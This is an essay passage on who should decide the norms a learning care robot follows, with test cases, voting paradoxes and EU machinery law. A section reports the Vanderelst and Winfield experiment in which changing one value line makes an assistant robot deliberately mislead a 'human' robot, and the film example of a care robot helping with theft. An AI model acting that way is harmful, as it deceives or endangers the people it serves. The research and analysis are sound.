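The first premise is too strong. When Ana brings the wrong tablets, her own aim of giving the evening dose is enough to show that the lesson is mistaken. Cal might also condemn theft when someone robs him, and a robot could then apply that standard to him. But a thief who doesn't object to any theft, even from himself, has no such standard for the robot to apply. The premise holds in that case, which is where the resident most needs protection.

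Somebody has to word a rule about theft and put it into the robot. This answers a possible objection to the second premise, that nobody invented the wrongness of theft. Similarly, a community's norms have no single author, but somebody chooses which people the robot learns them from. Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes a pilot study in which eight people ranked four ways for a delivery robot to behave when someone else needs the lift. The twelve situations varied by whether the mail was urgent, whether the person was already inside, and whether she had her hands free, carried something heavy or used a wheelchair. When the mail was urgent, participants preferred that the robot explain its errand and ask whether she was in a hurry. Otherwise, they preferred that it give way. The researchers then trained a real robot to act on these rankings, so the preferences of eight people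 set the rule for everyone who might meet it at a lift.

People disagree less than the third premise may suggest. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that published ethics guidelines for AI tend to converge on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But a mother and daughter can both value privacy and health and still disagree about whether a robot should report missed tablets. Cal's dissent is different because he probably couldn't defend a rule that let other people empty his drawer.

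The fourth premise has exceptions too. A robot in a care home can follow each resident's wishes in her own room, but it has to choose whether to tell the daughter about the tablets, and saying nothing amounts to choosing not to tell her.

The conclusion therefore holds for many matters, but it isn't an objection to having standards. Speed limits bind even drivers who think them too low. The people who set a standard need the right to decide it, which philosophers call legitimacy. A teacher is legitimate on a given matter if the people it affects have good reason to let her decide what the robot learns about it. A teacher can be reliable and kind without being legitimate. The neighbour who taught the robot to let in delivery drivers may have been both, but she lacked legitimacy because the door belonged to someone else.

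### Asking the people around the robot

In an essay on the film *Chappie*, in which a robot grows up among criminals, Malle imagines one person teaching a robot to share and another teaching it to steal. He thinks the robot should ask the community at large who the legitimate teacher is. Under this approach, which he calls democratic robot learning, programmers would build in a few norms, including harm prevention, politeness and respect, and leave the rest to the community.

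The best argument for letting a large majority of the community decide is that a community's norms are by definition what most of its members hold, so a large majority is good evidence of them. It also takes the decision away from both the thief and the manufacturer. But asking the community who the legitimate teacher is seems riskier than asking whether stealing is allowed, because people might vouch for a charming thief without knowing what he teaches. The main objection is that a majority can be unjust, particularly to people it doesn't count as members. Malle himself considers hostility between groups perhaps the greatest threat from robots that learn.

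Matthias Rolf, Nigel Crook and Jochen Steil want robots to learn what is socially acceptable instead of what is ideally ethical. The abstract for a University of Oxford talk on this approach, *From social interaction to ethical AI*, gives two reasons. First, much of the debate concerns dilemmas on which people themselves cannot agree. Second, a designer cannot vet a machine that keeps changing after its release the way she would vet an ordinary product, so the machine has to respond to social feedback. Their paper of the same title calls for built-in social rewards and suggests "needs" as a link between those rewards and the robot's goals. For example, a robot's need for acceptance might grow when people scold it, much as its need for power grows when its battery runs down.

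This approach can handle situations that no designer foresaw, and it can be used before philosophers agree. Its weakness is that only the people present can react, and in the afternoon that might be only Cal.

### Principles and procedures

The best argument for universal principles is that they protect people who are absent or outnumbered. But the people who write them may be mistaken or leave others out. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* cites critics who find that statements of AI values promote a narrow, expert-led view and shut out alternatives. It gives two reasons for involving more people: principles are legitimate only if those with a right to speak about them can do so, and nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

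Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the central challenge is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. For example, a Catholic nurse and a patient's atheist daughter may never agree on why lying is wrong, but they might agree on when a care robot may keep a secret. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation, and mentions projects that consult representative samples or the communities most affected.

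A fair procedure gives the losers a reason to accept the result, because they had their say and might win next time. But it can still reach a bad decision, and people disagree about which procedures are fair. Even a vote on who should take part requires someone to decide first who can vote. Even so, a procedure that includes the care home's foreign residents is plainly better than one that leaves them out.

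### Roles and owners

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system serving one person should meet the standards appropriate to its role, instead of simply satisfying that person's preferences. On this view, an AI assistant should aim to be a good assistant and treat people's ratings as evidence of what that requires, rather than aiming for high ratings.

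A standard based on the robot's role fits care work well, because nurses and carers already have detailed standards for consent, confidentiality and handling money. It also explains why the robot should not open a neighbour's letters for the resident, since no good carer would. The main objection is that people also decide what a role requires, and some roles have been unjust. A good servant in 1850 did many things that nobody should ask of a robot. The role of a home-care robot is also new, and the resident may see the robot as her employee while her daughter sees it as a monitor.

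The remaining option is to let the owner choose the settings. It is her home, she knows her own life best, and households can make different choices without overriding each other. But her choices affect other people. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) discusses the film *Robot and Frank*, in which an eldercare robot helps an old jewel thief steal. Frank says that nobody gets hurt except "those insurance company crooks", and the robot later repeats his words to justify the thefts. The owner may also not be the person who lives with the robot. If the frightened daughter bought it, she could set it to lock her mother in.

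### Three test cases

These positions give different answers in the following cases:

- **Care home:** Most residents and staff want the robot to serve foreign residents last.
- **Kitchen:** A family keeps separate utensils for meat and milk for religious reasons, in a town where hardly anyone else does.
- **Tablets:** The resident, who owns her robot, has skipped her tablets. She orders it to tell her daughter that she took them.

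| Who or what decides | Care home | Kitchen | Tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community consensus | Serves foreign residents last, unless a built-in norm prevents it | Mixes the utensils if it asks the town | Does what most people consulted want |
| Social acceptability | Probably serves them last, because most people approve | Keeps them apart, because the family objects to mixing | Lies if only the resident is there to react |
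| Universal principles | Treats everyone equally | Follows the family, because no principle applies | Refuses if there is a principle against lying |
| Fair procedure | Treats everyone equally if the foreign residents have a real say | Keeps them apart if the procedure leaves customs to households | Follows a rule agreed beforehand |
| Social role | Treats everyone equally, as a good carer would | Keeps them apart, as a good carer would | Refuses to lie but may keep her secret |
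| Owner's settings | Does what the management chooses | Keeps them apart | Lies |

The care home is the strongest case against relying on local opinion. Malle's built-in norm of respect might prevent the injustice, but then the standard would come from a principle rather than from the community. Asking a larger community could also help if the country as a whole is fairer than the home.

In the kitchen, asking more people makes things worse because the custom affects almost nobody outside the family. The town's opinion should not count, however many people share it. A robot that polls people therefore has to work out whom a question affects before choosing whom to ask.

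The case of the tablets is harder, because the resident has a strong claim to decide about her own medicine but a weaker claim to have the robot mislead her daughter. Gabriel distinguishes a person's instructions from her intentions and her interests. Here the instruction is to lie, the intention may be to stop her daughter from worrying or interfering, and her interests include her health. The robot could often serve the intention without lying, by saying that it doesn't discuss medicines and that the daughter should ask her mother. It would have to say this every time, even on evenings when the resident has taken the tablets, or the daughter could infer from a refusal that her mother had missed them. If missing a dose could kill the resident, a good carer would probably insist on telling a nurse.

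No single position works well in all three cases. The most defensible arrangement is probably for households to settle their own customs, with principles from a fair procedure protecting anyone those customs would harm.

### How voting and averaging fail

A fair procedure needs some way to combine people's views. Suppose the resident, her nurse and her daughter have to agree on what the robot does when she skips her tablets. Each gives three options a score from 0 to 10:

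| | Leave her alone | Remind her again | Tell the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Nurse | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Daughter | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 4.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

In a majority vote between two options at a time, leaving the resident alone beats reminding her, because the resident and the daughter prefer it. Reminding her beats telling the daughter, because the resident and the nurse prefer it. But telling the daughter beats leaving the resident alone, because the nurse and the daughter prefer it. Each option therefore loses to one of the others, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

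The result then depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the order can choose the outcome. If they first choose between leaving the resident alone and reminding her, and then vote between the winner and telling the daughter, the robot tells the daughter. If they start with reminding versus telling, it leaves the resident alone. If they start with telling versus leaving her alone, it reminds her.

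Averaging the scores avoids the circle, and reminding the resident wins with an average of 5.3. But if the daughter exaggerates her score for telling the daughter, raising it from 8 to 10, that option wins with 5.7. Even honest scores are hard to compare, because the resident's 0 may mean she would feel betrayed, while the nurse's 8 may reflect a mild professional preference.

Robots that learn from comparisons can run into the same problem. Suppose an engineer pools all nine comparisons (three people, three pairs) and fits one reward function with the formula that T-REX uses. Each option wins three of its six comparisons, so the best fit gives all three the same reward. The robot would then treat the household as indifferent, even though every member has preferences among the options.

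Social choice theory studies such methods of combining views. Its best-known result, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One condition is that no single person dictates the result, and another is that the group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two. Some methods can still be better than others, but each has some weakness, and designers should choose knowingly which one to accept.

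*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory to decide which people give feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. A later survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), covers work on when methods for training language models on human feedback provably violate desirable properties of this kind. Letting a household of three talk may be simpler. The nurse might explain that skipping one dose is harmless, which could change the daughter's scores and end the circle.

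### One changed line

Whoever chooses the standard, someone may be able to change it later. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how large a change it takes to turn a helpful robot into a harmful one. They used two 60-centimetre humanoid robots, one playing a human and the other its assistant. The floor had two buttons, one right and one wrong. Only the assistant knew which was which when the "human" set off towards one of them.

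About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up and scored the result for each of them:

$$q_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(d_j-0.25)}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance between robot $j$ and the wrong button. A robot standing on the wrong button scores 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant then chose the action with the highest total value $q$. The researchers changed only the line of code that defines this value:

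| Version | Value of an outcome | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | $q = q_{\text{human}}$ | Pointed to the right button when the "human" headed for the wrong one |
| Competitive | $q = q_{\text{robot}}$ | Went to the right button itself, whatever the "human" chose |
| Aggressive | $q = -q_{\text{human}}$ | Pointed to the wrong button when the "human" headed for the right one |

If the "human" is heading for the right button, doing nothing gives her a score of about 1, while pointing to the wrong button gives her 0.08. The helpful assistant therefore does nothing. With the minus sign, the values become −1 and −0.08, so the assistant deceives her by pointing to the wrong button. The assistant makes the same predictions in both versions, including that she will believe it.

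The "human" was a robot programmed to follow every hint, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a person would be fooled. But it suggests that a robot that can help someone by predicting her behaviour already has most of what it needs to harm her. Someone could also program a robot to deceive people from scratch, so giving robots ethical rules isn't the only source of danger. Still, a robot whose conduct depends on a few clear rules is easier to make harmful, because an attacker knows what to change.

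Alan Winfield became more pessimistic about ethical robots between 2016 and 2018. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he wrote that their benefits far outweighed the risks. He proposed requiring a robot to get a cryptographic ticket from a secure server before it could use its ethical functions. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he described three risks: a dishonest manufacturer could build in bad behaviour, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could change the rules of a whole fleet. By then he seriously doubted whether robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

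His remedy for bad settings is to prevent users from adjusting any. The tablets case shows why this is tempting. Suppose the robot values each outcome by a weighted sum of its effects on the resident and her daughter. The resident could then have her daughter deceived by setting the daughter's weight to zero, without having to make it negative, and a menu might describe that setting as "put my wishes first".

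Making everything unchangeable would go too far, because the family with separate utensils needs to adjust something. A better rule would let owners change customs but not how much weight the robot gives other people's losses. The manufacturer would then need a secure way to correct mistakes in the protected part, as with fixed principles. With Winfield's server, the robot carries on without its ethical rules if the check fails. A home-care robot should probably fall back on a few safe tasks instead.

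### What European law requires

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and must be supported by legislation. The European Union's main law on the physical safety of robots will soon be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

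The regulation refers to machines that learn as having "self-evolving behaviour or logic". Its main requirements for them are as follows:

- The manufacturer must assess the hazards it can foresee from the learning it intends the machine to do.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions. The control system must prevent any change to settings or rules that could create a hazard, whether the change comes from the machine or its operators. This explicitly includes the learning phase.
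- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, and these data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years.
- The machine must protect its safety-critical software against accidental or deliberate corruption, and collect evidence of any changes.

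Under these rules, no teacher could train a robot to exceed a speed limit that protects the people near it. Ordinary teaching probably wouldn't count as a "substantial modification", since that term covers only changes the manufacturer did not foresee or plan.

The rules do much less about Cal, because the regulation defines risk by the probability and degree of injury or damage to health, and his theft injures nobody. Serving foreign residents last might not injure anyone either. The limit to a defined task could help if the manufacturer lists the permitted tasks narrowly, but a task such as "fetching things in the home" would include fetching cash.

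A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of products that an outside body must check before sale, including safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers machines that learn after sale. Its definition of an AI system, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". But most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act that leaves the detailed requirements to other laws. The European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The Act's own requirements start on that date for high-risk AI in the other products it covers directly, and on 2 December 2027 for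 the high-risk uses it lists separately.

The new requirements may extend machinery law to prejudice, because bias is one of the risks that the AI Act's rules address. However, they will cover only high-risk systems, such as certain safety components. Under the 2026 regulation, software meant only for convenience or assisting users has no safety function, so a program that learns whom to serve first could fall outside the requirements.

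Technical standards fill in the details and are mostly voluntary. However, a manufacturer that follows an official European standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Standards for high-risk AI are late, which is one reason for the new dates. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. Winfield also recommends BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, although it is unlikely to stop a manufacturer that intends to cheat.

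The resident's own robot may fall outside the Machinery Regulation. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. If the authorities classify a home-care robot as such an appliance, the ban on hazardous changes during learning would apply to a robot built for care homes but not to the one in her flat.
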